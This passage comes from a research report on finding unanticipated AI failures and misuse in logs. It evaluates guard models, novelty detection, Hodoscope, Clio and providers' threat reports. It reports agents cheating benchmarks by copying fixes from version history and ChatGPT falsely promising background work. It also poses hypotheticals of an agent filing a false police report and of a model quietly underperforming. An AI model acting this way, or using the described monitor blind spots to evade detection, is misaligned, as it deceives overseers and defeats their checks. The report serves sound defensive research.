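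The last column gives the results when Feng and colleagues trained a guard model on six of the seven kinds of failure and tested it on the seventh. For every model, this raised the average more than the novelty scores did. They are still cautious about relying on more varied training data, because some of the seven kinds resemble each other. For Gemma 9B, adding only hidden tool calls to the training data raised recall on missing tools from 0.6% to 28.4%.

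To separate the effect of variety from this resemblance, they also trained guard models that each had just one extra kind of failure, and counted how many cases of a given kind at least one of the six relevant models caught. For Gemma 9B, the single model trained on all six extra kinds caught clearly more than those six combined on scheming (82% against 58%) and hidden tool calls (41% against 24%). On the other five kinds, it was within a few points of the combined count or worse. They conclude that variety helps only with some failures. The comparison may understate the benefit of variety, since six models that each flag 1% of safe conversations could together flag up to 6%.

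A company can't know in advance whether its next failure will resemble an old one. Even if it does, the benefit of training on old failures can vary greatly between models. Training on the other six kinds of failure raised recall on hidden tool calls to 41% for Gemma 9B but only to 0.5% for Qwen 32B.

### Harmless conversations in Swahili

The guard model alone flagged none of MOOD's 500 harmless conversations translated into Swahili. It flagged 10.9% when Feng and colleagues added perplexity and 98.4% when they added Mahalanobis distance, even though the threshold still gave a 1% false positive rate on safe English conversations.

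They then added 20 Swahili conversations to the data they used to calculate the distance. The false positive rate on Swahili fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, and the reported average recall stayed at 44.8%. A company can therefore remove most of the false alarms caused by one harmless change with only a few examples, once someone has noticed the change and confirmed that it is harmless.

Benign drift in real logs is more difficult because it mixes many changes, some of them small, whereas the translation changed one obvious property of every conversation and kept the content the same. Reviewers would have to find and check examples of each kind of change. If a rate of 7.6% applied to the 50,000 video-editing conversations in the earlier example, those conversations alone would still produce 3,800 false alarms, compared with 100 stalking requests.

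The fix could also hide misuse. The 20 conversations widen the spread of the known cases along the direction that separates Swahili from English, so harmful Swahili conversations would get lower novelty scores too. It's impossible to tell from the recall figure whether this happened, because none of the test sets consisted of harmful Swahili conversations.

Drift can make a perplexity score perform worse than chance. *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026) describes a network intrusion detector that uses a language model trained only on harmless system logs. On one part of the test data, its AUROC was below 0.5, meaning that harmless entries tended to look more surprising than malicious ones. The paper attributes this to a large volume of harmless patterns that appeared only in that part of the data, and reports similar behaviour from another detector.

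### Other tests that left out whole categories

Results from other 2026 studies vary as much as those for MOOD's seven kinds of failure. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a language model's activations, on 18 datasets of harmless prompts and attacks. With Llama 3.1 8B, the probes' AUROC was 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but 0.912 when each dataset in turn was left out of training. The probes had partly learned to recognise the datasets, for instance by their formatting.

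Fomin then left whole categories out of the training data. Accuracy on plainly harmful requests fell to 44.6%, from 71.1% when one dataset was left out at a time. For jailbreaks and for instructions hidden in emails or tool results, it fell by about a percentage point. The jailbreak result is weaker evidence than it looks, because some mixed datasets that also contain jailbreaks appear to have stayed in the training data.

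*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports a more favourable result after removing four randomly chosen risk topics from a guard model's training data. On three of them, the model did about as well as one trained on every topic. On the fourth, copyright violations, its accuracy fell to 62.2%. The remaining training data may well have included topics similar to the first three, such as another form of abusive language, whereas a copyright violation looks much more like an ordinary request.

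Another approach is to give a language model a written question about each conversation. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) trained models to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, then asked them whether an AI agent had done anything dangerous that nobody had requested. Training on the cyberattack task gave 75% of the improvement that training directly on the agent task would have given. Someone still has to write the question, but it can be broad enough to cover failures that nobody has specifically foreseen.

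But the trained models sometimes ignored the question. One model trained on harmful requests still answered yes to them when asked whether the user was French. A model trained only on cyberattacks also flagged chemical harms and misinformation when asked only about cyberattacks. Martin and Roger treat this as an error, though someone looking for new kinds of misuse might welcome it. Further training in following general instructions mostly corrected both problems.

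In *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for detecting AI agents that go rogue, a language model used as a judge scored only 0.02 lower on average when a category's examples were removed from its instructions. But the model had probably learned about such behaviour elsewhere. Fixed text-matching rules scored 0.07 lower on average when a category was left out, and 0.14 lower on supply-chain attacks, in which an agent tampers with software that others rely on.

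Such tests are still uncommon for monitors of AI agents. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed eleven studies of these detectors. Eight included some limited change between training and test data, such as new tasks, new prompt styles or unseen kinds of anomaly, and the other three included none.

### High scores on familiar categories

Two other evaluations report much higher detection rates than MOOD, but neither tested categories known to be absent from training. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) introduced BELLS, a benchmark with 11 categories of harm and three families of jailbreak. The paper compared specialised monitoring products with general language models that were asked whether a prompt was harmful. GPT-4 caught about 87% of harmful prompts, direct and disguised, and flagged 1.5% of harmless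 ones. LLM Guard, one of the products, recognised some sophisticated jailbreaks but caught none of the direct requests in nine of the 11 categories.

Mariaccia and colleagues conclude that detecting varied misuse requires general ability. *False Sense of Security* (2025) supports this. It found that probes did poorly on unfamiliar data, while the language models being probed classified prompts accurately when asked directly. But BELLS can't show how either kind of monitor would handle a truly new harm. Mariaccia and colleagues didn't train the monitors, so they couldn't control the training data, and GPT-4's very probably covered all 11 categories. Even so, GPT-4 caught only 30% of the harmful requests for expert advice. Classifying those requests probably depends more on what a policy allows than on recognising obvious harm.

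In MOOD, asking a model directly worked badly. A version of Gemma 9B trained to follow instructions, but without specialised safety training, caught only 50.1% of familiar unsafe conversations and an average of 13.6% across the seven unfamiliar kinds. It occasionally rated safe conversations as very unsafe, so keeping false alarms at 1% required an extreme threshold. However, it caught more hidden tool calls than the guard model, 14.7% compared with 2.8%. The models in BELLS were much more capable, which probably explains most of the difference in results, and newer models may do better still.

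The other evaluation tested a monitor that Reflection AI built for its model Beam. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes the monitor, a small classifier trained to read Beam's activations at every token and detect misuse for cyberattacks. Its training data contained over a million labelled passages from sessions with AI agents. At a threshold meant to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, the monitor caught 93.1% of harmful passages in new sessions, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a large language model that read the text. When the task was only to flag the right sessions, the results were much closer, at 94.1% for the monitor and 92.6% for Kimi K3.

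The test sessions were new, but they came from the same sources as the training data and were labelled by the same procedure under the same policy. No category of cyber misuse was left out of training. When Alfano and colleagues trained the monitor only on artificial attack sessions, it scored 0.698 on sessions from real deployment and outside suppliers, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.836 after training on a similar amount of data from all the sources. Unfamiliar sources therefore caused a large drop even though the subject was still cyber misuse.

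At the same threshold, the monitor flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from an outside dataset, so unfamiliar but harmless data caused few false alarms. Like the guard model that ignored Swahili, it looks for signs of known harm, so novelty alone should not trigger it. Alfano and colleagues expect that extending such monitors to other harms, such as help with biological weapons, will require separate training data, policies and evaluations for each.

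## How have unanticipated failures and misuse been found in practice?

Somebody has to notice a new kind of harm before a company can train a monitor on it. As far as the published accounts show, none of the discoveries below came from a fitted rejection class. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes the closest thing to one, a tool for finding misbehaviour by AI agents. The tool looks for actions that are more common in one group of agents than in others, and a person then decides whether those actions are wrong.

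### Comparing groups of agents

One example from Zhong and colleagues comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix real software bugs. Some agents had used the command "git log" to read the project's version history, where they could find and copy the official fix. Zhong and colleagues showed one such action to Claude Opus 4.6, which described it as "a routine investigation step". After they explained the trick, the model flagged the same action as a problem. This was one action and one model, but it illustrates why asking a model to look for anything suspicious may not be enough.

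Hodoscope doesn't need a description of the trick. It works like this:

1. A language model summarises each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why. The summaries leave out the names of files and projects, so searching for a function looks the same in any project.
2. An embedding model turns each summary into 3,072 numbers. A method called t-SNE, which tries to keep similar items close together, then reduces these to two, giving a map with one point per action.
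3. Hodoscope estimates each group's density across the map by replacing every point with a small Gaussian bump and adding up the bumps.
4. From each group's density, it subtracts the average density of the other groups.

With $G$ groups, the result for group $g$ at point $x$ of the map is

$$\Delta_g(x)=\hat f_g(x)-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{g'\neq g}\hat f_{g'}(x)$$

The map is red where this difference is positive, and a reviewer can click on the points there to read the actions. Hodoscope also suggests a reading order. At each step, it multiplies a weight that grows with $\Delta_g$ by the distance to the nearest action already on the list, then adds the action with the highest product. The distance factor keeps the reviewer from reading many copies of the same behaviour.

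Zhong and colleagues made their main discovery on Commit0, a benchmark in which an agent must rewrite code that has been removed from a software project. They compared 15 models and noticed a cluster of version-history commands that was distinctive of MiniMax-M2.5. The original code was still in the project's history, and the model was copying it. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12.5 points each.

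All these scores are multiples of one sixteenth, so they probably come from 16 tasks. MiniMax-M2.5's score fell by five tasks and the others' by two each. A drop of two tasks could partly be chance. But MiniMax-M2.5's running time also rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds, which suggests it now had to write the code itself.

The developers of Hodoscope also used it to rediscover two known problems. A model called iQuest-Coder had used the same history trick on SWE-bench, and GPT-5 had cheated on ImpossibleBench, whose tasks can only be passed by cheating. In all three cases, the developers needed less than ten minutes and read at most 12 actions.

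### How much reading it saves

Zhong and colleagues then measured how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching the first clear case of cheating. These are averages over ten runs:

| | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Share of actions that are clear cheating | 17.3% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Hodoscope without the comparison between groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
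| HDBSCAN | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Hodoscope reduces the number of actions a person has to read 6- to 23-fold compared with reading in random order. On Commit0, cheating was so common that this meant reading only five fewer actions. The comparison between groups also made little difference on two of the three benchmarks, where the cheating was so densely clustered that starting with the group's most common kinds of action was enough to find it.

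Zhong and colleagues fitted HDBSCAN, a standard clustering method, to the other groups' actions and ranked the target group's actions by how poorly they matched any cluster, much as a novelty score does. Although they chose its settings using the true answers, it did worse than Hodoscope on every benchmark and worse than a random order on SWE-bench. Their explanation is that HDBSCAN can't distinguish an isolated oddity from a concentrated pattern that only one group shows. This is some of the best evidence that looking for new behaviour as a group works better than scoring each case separately. A rejection class is based on the same idea.

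The figures slightly overstate how well the method works. They count only actions from the group already known to cheat. A reviewer who didn't know which of the 15 models on Commit0 to suspect would have had to start with 15 lists. The test also used a fixed rule to identify cheating, so it assumes that the reviewer would recognise it.

### Density differences and rejection classes

The two approaches are closely related. Suppose one group is a sample of known harmless conversations with density $f_0$, and the other is a new batch in which an unseen class with density $f_{\text{new}}$ has share $\pi$. If the harmless conversations haven't changed, the difference between the groups is

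$$\Delta(x)=(1-\pi)f_0(x)+\pi f_{\text{new}}(x)-f_0(x)=\pi\{f_{\text{new}}(x)-f_0(x)\}$$

The difference is positive exactly where the unseen class is denser than the known one. The analyst can find those places without running EM, choosing a number of components or assuming that the unseen class is Gaussian.

But the difference gives only a lower bound on the unseen share. In the photograph example, the share of conversations without photographs is 20 percentage points lower in the batch than in the training data, and the share with two photographs is 20 points higher, so at least 20% of the batch must be new. The smallest ratio raises that bound to 40%, and the density ratio model estimates the share at 67%, if its assumption is right. Unlike Hodoscope, a rejection class also gives each conversation a probability of being new.

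Because the difference is proportional to $\pi$, it gives more weight to large groups. In the earlier example of a month's logs, with 50,000 requests about a new video tool and 100 stalking requests, the video requests would carry 500 times as much weight on the map. Blanchard and colleagues' ranking divides the densities instead of subtracting them, so it would put both groups near the top if known conversations almost never look like either. But in practice, ratios are very unreliable where there are few known cases.

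The smoothing makes small groups even harder to see. If 10 million conversations were spread over the map in a rough bell shape, and Hodoscope's rule set the width of the bumps, 100 stalking requests at a single point would raise the density there by only about 1% of the map's average. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour found in very few records may not form a visible cluster. The cheating in their tests made up at least 1.1% of the target group's actions, over a thousand times the stalking requests' share of the conversations.

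Hodoscope also needs a suitable comparison group, and the signal weakens if the misbehaviour is equally common in every group. For deployment logs, the obvious comparison is between this month and last month, which also picks up all the benign drift. Comparing new accounts with established ones in the same month would remove any drift the two groups share, but also any misuse they share, so an analyst would probably want to try several comparisons.

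All three tests used coding benchmarks, and Zhong and colleagues developed the summary instructions on coding actions, so the summaries could hide other kinds of misuse. For example, the summary "identified a place from a photograph, to find out where it was taken" would fit a stalker and a traveller equally well. Cost is less of an obstacle. Processing 11,855 actions cost about $35, so 10 million conversations of similar length would cost roughly $30,000, and cheaper models worked about as well.

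Once a person has identified a new behaviour, the next step is to teach a monitor to detect it. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating to the instructions of four language models that were judging whether GPT-5 and other agents had cheated on ImpossibleBench. The examples helped the two weakest judges, but for the strongest, GPT-5.4-mini, recall at a 5% false positive rate fell from 86% to 58%. They suspect that the examples made it focus on particular tricks and rely less on its own broader judgement, in which case teaching a monitor about one new behaviour could make it worse at detecting others.

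### When users become unhappy

Another way to find failures is to look at how people react to them. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI did this with past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allowed it. Language models looked for conversations in which the user's mood got worse, then judged whether ChatGPT had done anything to cause it. OpenAI did not tell the models which failures to expect. Models then grouped the findings to show which problems recurred.

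In one conversation, ChatGPT promised to work on a task in the background and gave delivery times. It could not work in the background, and the user waited for hours. In another, the user's request was ambiguous, and ChatGPT wrote an Excel macro that deleted entire rows. The mistake became clear only when the user returned, surprised and annoyed, to report the missing data.

Conversations with falling sentiment were about twice as likely as others to violate the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Falling sentiment is a fairly weak signal by itself. If sentiment fell in 10% of conversations and 1% of the rest contained a violation, then 100,000 conversations would include 200 violations among the 10,000 with falling sentiment and 900 among the other 90,000. A search restricted to those 10,000 would miss 82% of the violations, and 98% of the conversations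 it examined would contain none. The method's usefulness therefore depends heavily on the judges.

Sheahan gives two reasons to trust the judges. Their findings reproduced known differences between models, for example that users found GPT-5 less warm than GPT-4o. In a test with expert labels, GPT-5 was also a better judge than o3, which was better than the older o1, so newer models may improve further. But the first check covers only differences that people already knew about, and the test contained a higher proportion of problems than real traffic does, so a larger share of the judges' alarms would be false in real traffic.

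The signal is also likely to miss failures that users enjoy or never discover. Extreme sycophancy, one of the failures that Feng and colleagues left out of their monitors' training, may well keep a user happy. Users have no reason to be upset if they don't know that an assistant has secretly emailed their data or left a security hole in their code. An agent working alone for hours may have no user to react. Sheahan reports that the judges found some problems that users seemed not to have noticed, but only in conversations where sentiment had fallen anyway.

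For misuse, the signal may even be reversed, since a stalker will be satisfied if the model gives him the address he wants and annoyed if it refuses. The study did find one probable scam, in which ChatGPT polished a message begging someone for a gift card. The judges noticed it because the begging messages themselves were full of distress, and Sheahan calls this a fortunate catch.

### Clustering live traffic

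Companies can also cluster conversations without a comparison group or a sign that anything went wrong. *Clio* (2024) describes an early system of this kind, which Anthropic used on millions of conversations with Claude. A language model describes the main features of each conversation, leaving out personal details. The system then embeds and clusters these descriptions, and another model summarises each cluster so that staff can see what people are doing without reading their conversations.

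Clio's findings included a group of accounts that were generating spam in a coordinated way, which is evidence that clustering can reveal misuse in deployment logs. But coordinated spam is a favourable case for clustering, because it involves many similar conversations. Anthropic also used Clio to watch for unknown problems at uncertain times, such as before elections or when releasing new capabilities.

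Clio's privacy protections make rare misuse harder to find. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how an attacker might extract private information from the system, explains that Clio discards clusters with few users or few conversations, for example fewer than 50 conversations. If the analyst ran Clio on a random tenth of the month's logs, the sample would include only about ten of the 100 stalking requests, so Clio would discard even a cluster containing all of them and nothing else. On the full logs, the requests might pass the limit if Clio grouped them together, but it could also put them in a much larger cluster of innocent questions about photographs. A lower limit would help safety staff but somewhat weaken privacy.

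Later methods keep much of this sequence, but Hodoscope adds a comparison between groups, and the OpenAI study clusters explanations of what went wrong instead of whole conversations.

*LPDetective* (Luo, Shen and Wu, 2025) has a narrower target, the repeated prompts of automated programs. It first groups messages by technical traces of the sender. Within each group, it clusters messages that can be turned into one another by changing only a few characters. It then turns each cluster into a text pattern with gaps, such as a request to plan an advertising campaign for a product whose name varies, and raises an alarm when a new message matches a pattern.

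In a set of 118,000 messages to Microsoft's Bing Copilot, LPDetective caught 93.4% of the bot messages, and 94.6% of the messages it flagged came from bots. It took about 0.3 seconds per 1,000 messages. These results are for a problem that was repetitive and common, with bots sending 28% of the messages. A few of the patterns involved pornography or gambling, but many were for ordinary tasks such as translation and counted as abuse because they were automated.

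LPDetective can find a pattern without labelled examples, but only after the pattern has been repeated. Luo, Shen and Wu concede that it may be slow to identify new patterns. It would also work less well if an attacker used a language model to write every message differently.

### What the providers' reports reveal

The best public record of how misuse comes to light is in the threat reports that AI companies publish. They cover only what a company found and chose to describe, so they can't show how much it missed. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic gives the origin of each of nine influence operations, which are covert attempts to manipulate public opinion:

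| First lead | Operations |
|---|---:|
| Internal investigations | 5 |
| Internal detection systems | 2 |
| Tips from outside | 2 |

One tip came from researchers who track the Russian mercenary company Wagner, and the other from OpenAI, which had noticed a banned user returning to its own service. The "internal investigations" category is vague because an investigation might have started with a classifier alert, but Anthropic directly credits detection systems for only two of the nine.

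The report's section on conventional weapons gives the clearest example of a new kind of misuse becoming a known one. Anthropic says it identified this category after its previous report, in November 2025. Four of the six cases came from investigations into suspected weapons development. One involved a group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket and returned within hours of a failed test launch to find out what had gone wrong. Investigators found misuse that fit no known category, as a rejection class would have to do. Anthropic has since launched classifiers for explosives and weapons development.

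A classifier provided the first lead in one of the biological cases when it blocked a request for help with a grant application to study changes that could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude in places where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform also had a fallback to a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator regained access within days. The classifier detected a harm it already covered, but the platform was less familiar, and no single prompt would have revealed it.

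In two cases involving toxins, the biological classifier let most of the work through. Anthropic had designed it to keep novices from making known weapons, but the researchers in these cases were working on new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons. Anthropic also searched by user instead of by content, examining 30 days of activity by people associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

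### Ordinary requests from suspicious accounts

In many of these cases, the individual conversations would have looked harmless. A Chinese company used Claude to run over 4,700 fake personas on dating apps, and these personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Anthropic notes that the instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-playing app and that no single exchange revealed the deception. A Russian buyer of restricted goods mostly asked for help with price requests and supplier searches. The Yemeni group spread its work over many sessions so that none revealed the whole project.

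A mixture model fitted to single conversations would probably put all of these in the harmless class. One fitted to whole accounts might do better, since 2.36 million messages from one dating operation is unusual. OpenAI (2025) likewise describes its approach as looking at patterns in a user's behaviour instead of isolated interactions. But an operator can easily split activity across accounts. The person behind a fake-news operation in Bangladesh rotated through 29.

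Some of the most useful evidence comes from outside the logs. *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an investigation of a Cambodian scam network that began with a lead from WhatsApp. OpenAI (2025) banned accounts that overlapped with hacking groups the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity were already tracking. Someone had apparently used the email address behind one of the accounts to send phishing messages, a connection that analysis of the conversations alone could not have revealed.

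Occasionally the logs contain evidence of misuse that can be recognized without statistics. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) mentions a user who asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer".

Investigators may also recognise a new tactic only after they have found the people using it. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts that posed as Chinese immigrants in America and encouraged a YouTuber to persuade a former Chinese police officer to criticise the United States. This tactic appeared new to OpenAI. The same accounts also produced batches of political comments, which is a familiar form of manipulation. OpenAI doesn't explain how it first found the accounts, so it may have found them through the comments.

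Investigators often combine automated and human methods. Anthropic used both to identify the 832 accounts in the study of cyber misuse described in the introduction, then updated its classifiers and activation probes with what it learned. A rejection class could give investigators another source of leads, which they could check against information from outside the logs.

### One harmful act and a quiet drop in effort

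Some failures by the models themselves would be hard to find with most of these methods. For example, an AI agent might, during a test, submit a false crime report through a form on a real police website.

Methods that depend on clusters are badly suited to detecting this kind of failure, because a single action can do the harm. Even a novelty score might not rank the report highly, since agents fill in web forms all the time. This form is different because real police officers will read it. A simple rule that flags anything a test agent sends to a government website would catch it, but somebody has to think of that rule in advance.

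Other failures would be visible only across many tasks. For example, a model might quietly put less effort into one kind of coding task, completing 10% of those tasks but 16% of otherwise similar ones.

Coding tasks often fail, so a monitor that reads one record at a time has little evidence of a problem. If the tasks were independent, an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size would require about 490 tasks of each kind. A comparison between groups, such as Hodoscope's, might reveal the problem sooner if the model's actions also differed, for instance because it kept abandoning solutions that worked. But someone would first have to think of comparing those two kinds of task.

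### Faster and cheaper, but not new

Misuse can also become much more harmful while still relying on familiar techniques. Anthropic found that none of the cyber operations in its September report depended on an entirely new technique. But one person could hand over more of the work to AI than before, and some break-ins took only two or three hours.

In open-set label shift terms, this is mostly a known class becoming more common. The estimators described earlier can measure such a change because they estimate the shares of known classes as well as the unseen share. But the estimate of the unseen share could correctly stay close to zero while the number of attacks multiplied.

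## How could one tell whether such a detector works on misuse logs?

There appears to be no published test of an EM-fitted rejection class on AI misuse logs. The design below is therefore a proposal, based partly on tests with other kinds of data.

The closest of these uses login records. Ghantasala, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data*, planted five kinds of artificial suspicious activity in real logs from Los Alamos National Laboratory. They trained a classifier on four of the kinds and tested it on the fifth. The classifier could reject a case if its confidence was low or if the case lay far from the training examples. It could also label a case as routine activity. Here is what happened to the 40 test cases of each kind:

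| Kind left out of training | Rejected as unknown | Labelled as routine | Labelled as another kind |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reconnaissance (trying many unfamiliar computers) | 37 | 3 | 0 |
| Brute force (many failed logins) | 12 | 24 | 4 |
| Use of stolen credentials | 12 | 12 | 16 |
| Misconfiguration | 8 | 7 | 25 |
| Low-and-slow access (a few quiet logins at night) | 1 | 33 | 6 |

These figures assume that an earlier stage had already flagged every planted case as unusual, so a complete system would do worse. The method also scored each case separately, without fitting a class to the new cases. Still, the figures range from 1 to 37, so a tester who hid only one category would learn little.

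Other researchers have used individual parts of this design. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) trains on all but one type of jailbreak and tests on the type left out. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) uses best bin estimation, which PULSE also uses, to detect AI-written text as its distribution changes.

### Hiding a known category

Nobody can score a detector on misuse that nobody has recognised, because there are no labels for it. The test therefore has to treat a known category as if it were new:

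1. Take the logs from a past window, such as April, and embed every conversation.
2. Choose a category that reviewers have already labelled, such as romance fraud, and remove every example of it from April.
3. Fit the known classes to the remaining labelled conversations.
4. Run EM on the logs from May, which contain romance fraud at a chosen rate, without showing it any labels.
5. Use the labels to check what a reviewer reading the rejection class would have found, and when.
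6. Run EM again on May with the romance fraud removed. Whatever is still in the rejection class comes from drift or a poor fit.

The tester then repeats this with other categories. *Text Meets Topology* (2025) hides classes chosen at random, classes that resemble the remaining ones, or classes that differ from them. All three choices would be useful here, since a rejection class may find romance fraud much more easily when the known classes include no other fraud.

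Even ten categories would leave a lot of uncertainty. If the method found all ten, its failure rate on similar categories could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. The labelled categories are also ones that somebody has already noticed, so they are probably easier to find than misuse that nobody has noticed.

Real cases of misuse test a detector better than artificial ones. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* reports that a simple classifier based on word counts reached an AUROC of 0.999 on AgentDrift, a benchmark of artificial agent sessions. The sessions came from templates that differed between categories, so that "2026", for example, appeared in 74% of the harmless training sessions but in under 5% of the attacked ones. On sessions from a different benchmark, the same classifier scored 0.520, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.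 A rejection class could likewise find planted misuse by recognising the style of the program that generated it.

### Realistic rates and changing traffic

In the eleven evaluations that the same paper reviewed, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test sets that mixed them with normal cases. None of the eleven varied this share. For a fixed detector, anyone can calculate precision, the fraction of alerts that are correct, at any prevalence $p$:

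$$\text{precision}=\frac{p\times\text{recall}}{p\times\text{recall}+(1-p)\times\text{false positive rate}}$$

One of the paper's detectors had an AUROC of 0.879, a recall of 77% and a false positive rate of 19%. At those rates, its precision would be 7.6% if 2% of sessions were attacks, and 0.4% if 0.1% were. If 1 in 100,000 sessions were attacks, about one alert in 25,000 would be correct.

This shortcut doesn't work for a fitted rejection class, because the class depends on how many new cases the batch contains. EM might fit a component to romance fraud at 1% of traffic and none at 0.01%. The tester therefore has to thin out the hidden category, for example to 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001% of traffic, and refit the model on several random draws at each rate.

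Testing at the lowest prevalence requires a lot of data. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) draws on about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 from two weeks of real use. At a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, a sample of that size would contain only seven hidden cases, so each miss would lower recall by 14 percentage points. Planting more cases would make the test easier than real use. Unrealistic numbers caused a different problem for Ghantasala and colleagues, who planted about 25 cases a day in a system that could raise only about ten alerts a day, so it had to miss most of them.

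The windows should include a quiet month, a month with a major product launch, and pairs of months further apart. The harmless conversations should be a random sample of real traffic, because the choice of harmless cases can affect the results as much as drift does. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide*, the detector's precision at a 2% attack rate was 11.7% when the other sessions were ordinary and 3.9% when they were harmless but designed to look suspicious.

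April's labelled examples need the same care. In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out that sessions verified as safe are often ones a monitor accepted, which differ from the safe sessions it flagged by mistake. If April's harmless class contained only accepted conversations, May's rejection class could fill with harmless conversations of the kind the monitor tends to flag.

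### What to compare it with

A rejection class is worth its extra complexity only if it finds more misuse than simpler methods for the same amount of reading. Yan and colleagues compare methods this way, counting the false alarms each one finds when reviewers can check only a fixed share of all alarms. For misuse logs, the budget might be 1,000 conversations.

Random review is the obvious baseline. A second baseline, ranking conversations by Mahalanobis distance, would show whether fitting a class improves on scoring each case separately. A third, density differences between April and May, as in Hodoscope, would show whether EM improves on a simple comparison of groups. Simple methods can outperform more complex detectors. On real activity by a red team (a group that imitates attackers), Ghantasala and colleagues' detector had an AUROC of 0.73, while ranking users by how many unfamiliar computers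 they contacted gave 0.76.

The fourth rival is a language model that reads every conversation and judges whether it is harmful, without being told about the hidden category. *What Standard Evaluations Hide* tested a judge of this kind by asking Claude Sonnet 5.5 whether each of an agent's actions served the user's request. On one benchmark, the judge flagged 88% of hijacked sessions and 3.8% of harmless ones. At those rates, a judge reading 10 million conversations would raise about 380,000 false alarms, and about one alarm in 4,300 would be for one of the 100 stalking requests from the earlier example.

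It would also help to train an ordinary classifier with the hidden category's labels. This would show whether the embedding contains the necessary information, though it isn't a fair comparison because the detector doesn't get those labels. If both fail, the embedding is probably at fault. If only the rejection class fails, the embedding contains the information and the method isn't using it. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found the second pattern in 19 tests on unfamiliar classes. Classifiers trained with labels had AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without labels matched them.

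### What to measure

The basic measure of success is the share of the hidden class that the detector assigns to the rejection class. The tester should also record which class the detector assigned each missed case to, as Ghantasala and colleagues did, because a reviewer might still see a case labelled as another kind of abuse but would never see one labelled harmless.

Repeated messages can distort this share. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) found that 37.4% of the user messages a word list flagged in chat logs were exact copies of an earlier flagged message. The 6,403 messages flagged as jailbreaks contained only 2,199 distinct texts. A method that found a few popular templates could recover most of a category's messages while missing most of its distinct texts, so the tester should count both.

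The error in the estimated size of the class is a separate measure. In the earlier example with 100 stalking requests and 50,000 video edits, the method recovered every stalking request but estimated a share about 500 times too large. In the second run, without the hidden category, the estimate would only fall from 0.501% to 0.500%, because nearly all of it came from the video edits.

Reviewers probably care most about how many cases they have to read before the first true find, and Zhong and colleagues used this measure to evaluate Hodoscope. An average should include the runs in which reviewers found nothing, since those are the worst failures.

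Time to detection runs from the arrival of the first hidden case until a reviewer confirms one. Refitting the model more often can shorten the wait, but each batch then contains fewer new cases. In the earlier example, adding a component for a month's 100 stalking requests would improve the BIC if it raised the log-likelihood by about 24 per request. A weekly batch would have only about 25 of these requests, and the gain would have to be about 89 per request, so a weekly fit could miss a class that a monthly fit would find.

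### How much would reviewers have to read?

If a fraction $p$ of conversations are misuse, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen ones include none is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the number needed for a 95% chance of at least one find:

$$n=\frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

At a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, this gives the earlier figure of about 300,000 conversations. Reading them at one a minute would take 5,000 hours. In the rejection class, where 0.2% of conversations are misuse, reading 1,500 is enough, which would take 25 hours.

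This saving depends on the new misuse actually entering the rejection class. If the class contains the same 50,000 video edits but only some of the 100 stalking requests, the reading increases quickly:

| Stalking requests in the rejection class | Conversations to read for a 95% chance of a find |
|---:|---:|
| 100 | about 1,500 |
| 10 | about 13,000 |
| 1 | about 47,500 |
| 0 | no number is enough |

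In the last row, reviewers could read all 50,000 conversations and wrongly conclude that there was no new misuse, so they still need to review a random sample of the other conversations.

Separate components could reduce the reading further. If the video edits split into 500 components and the stalking requests had one of their own, reading one conversation from each of the 501 components would be certain to find a stalking request. If only half the conversations in the stalking component were stalking requests, reading one from each component would find a stalking request half the time, and reading five from each would find one 97% of the time.

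A model judge could also screen the rejection class before people read it. With the rates above, it would send reviewers about 1,900 video edits and 88 stalking requests, and they would need to read only about 70 of these. But the same judge flagged 31% of the harmless sessions on AgentDrift, and at that rate reviewers would need to read about 530. Both figures assume that the judge recognises stalking requests as well as it recognises hijacked agents, which is doubtful when a stalker and a traveller ask similar questions.

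### When the hidden category isn't really hidden

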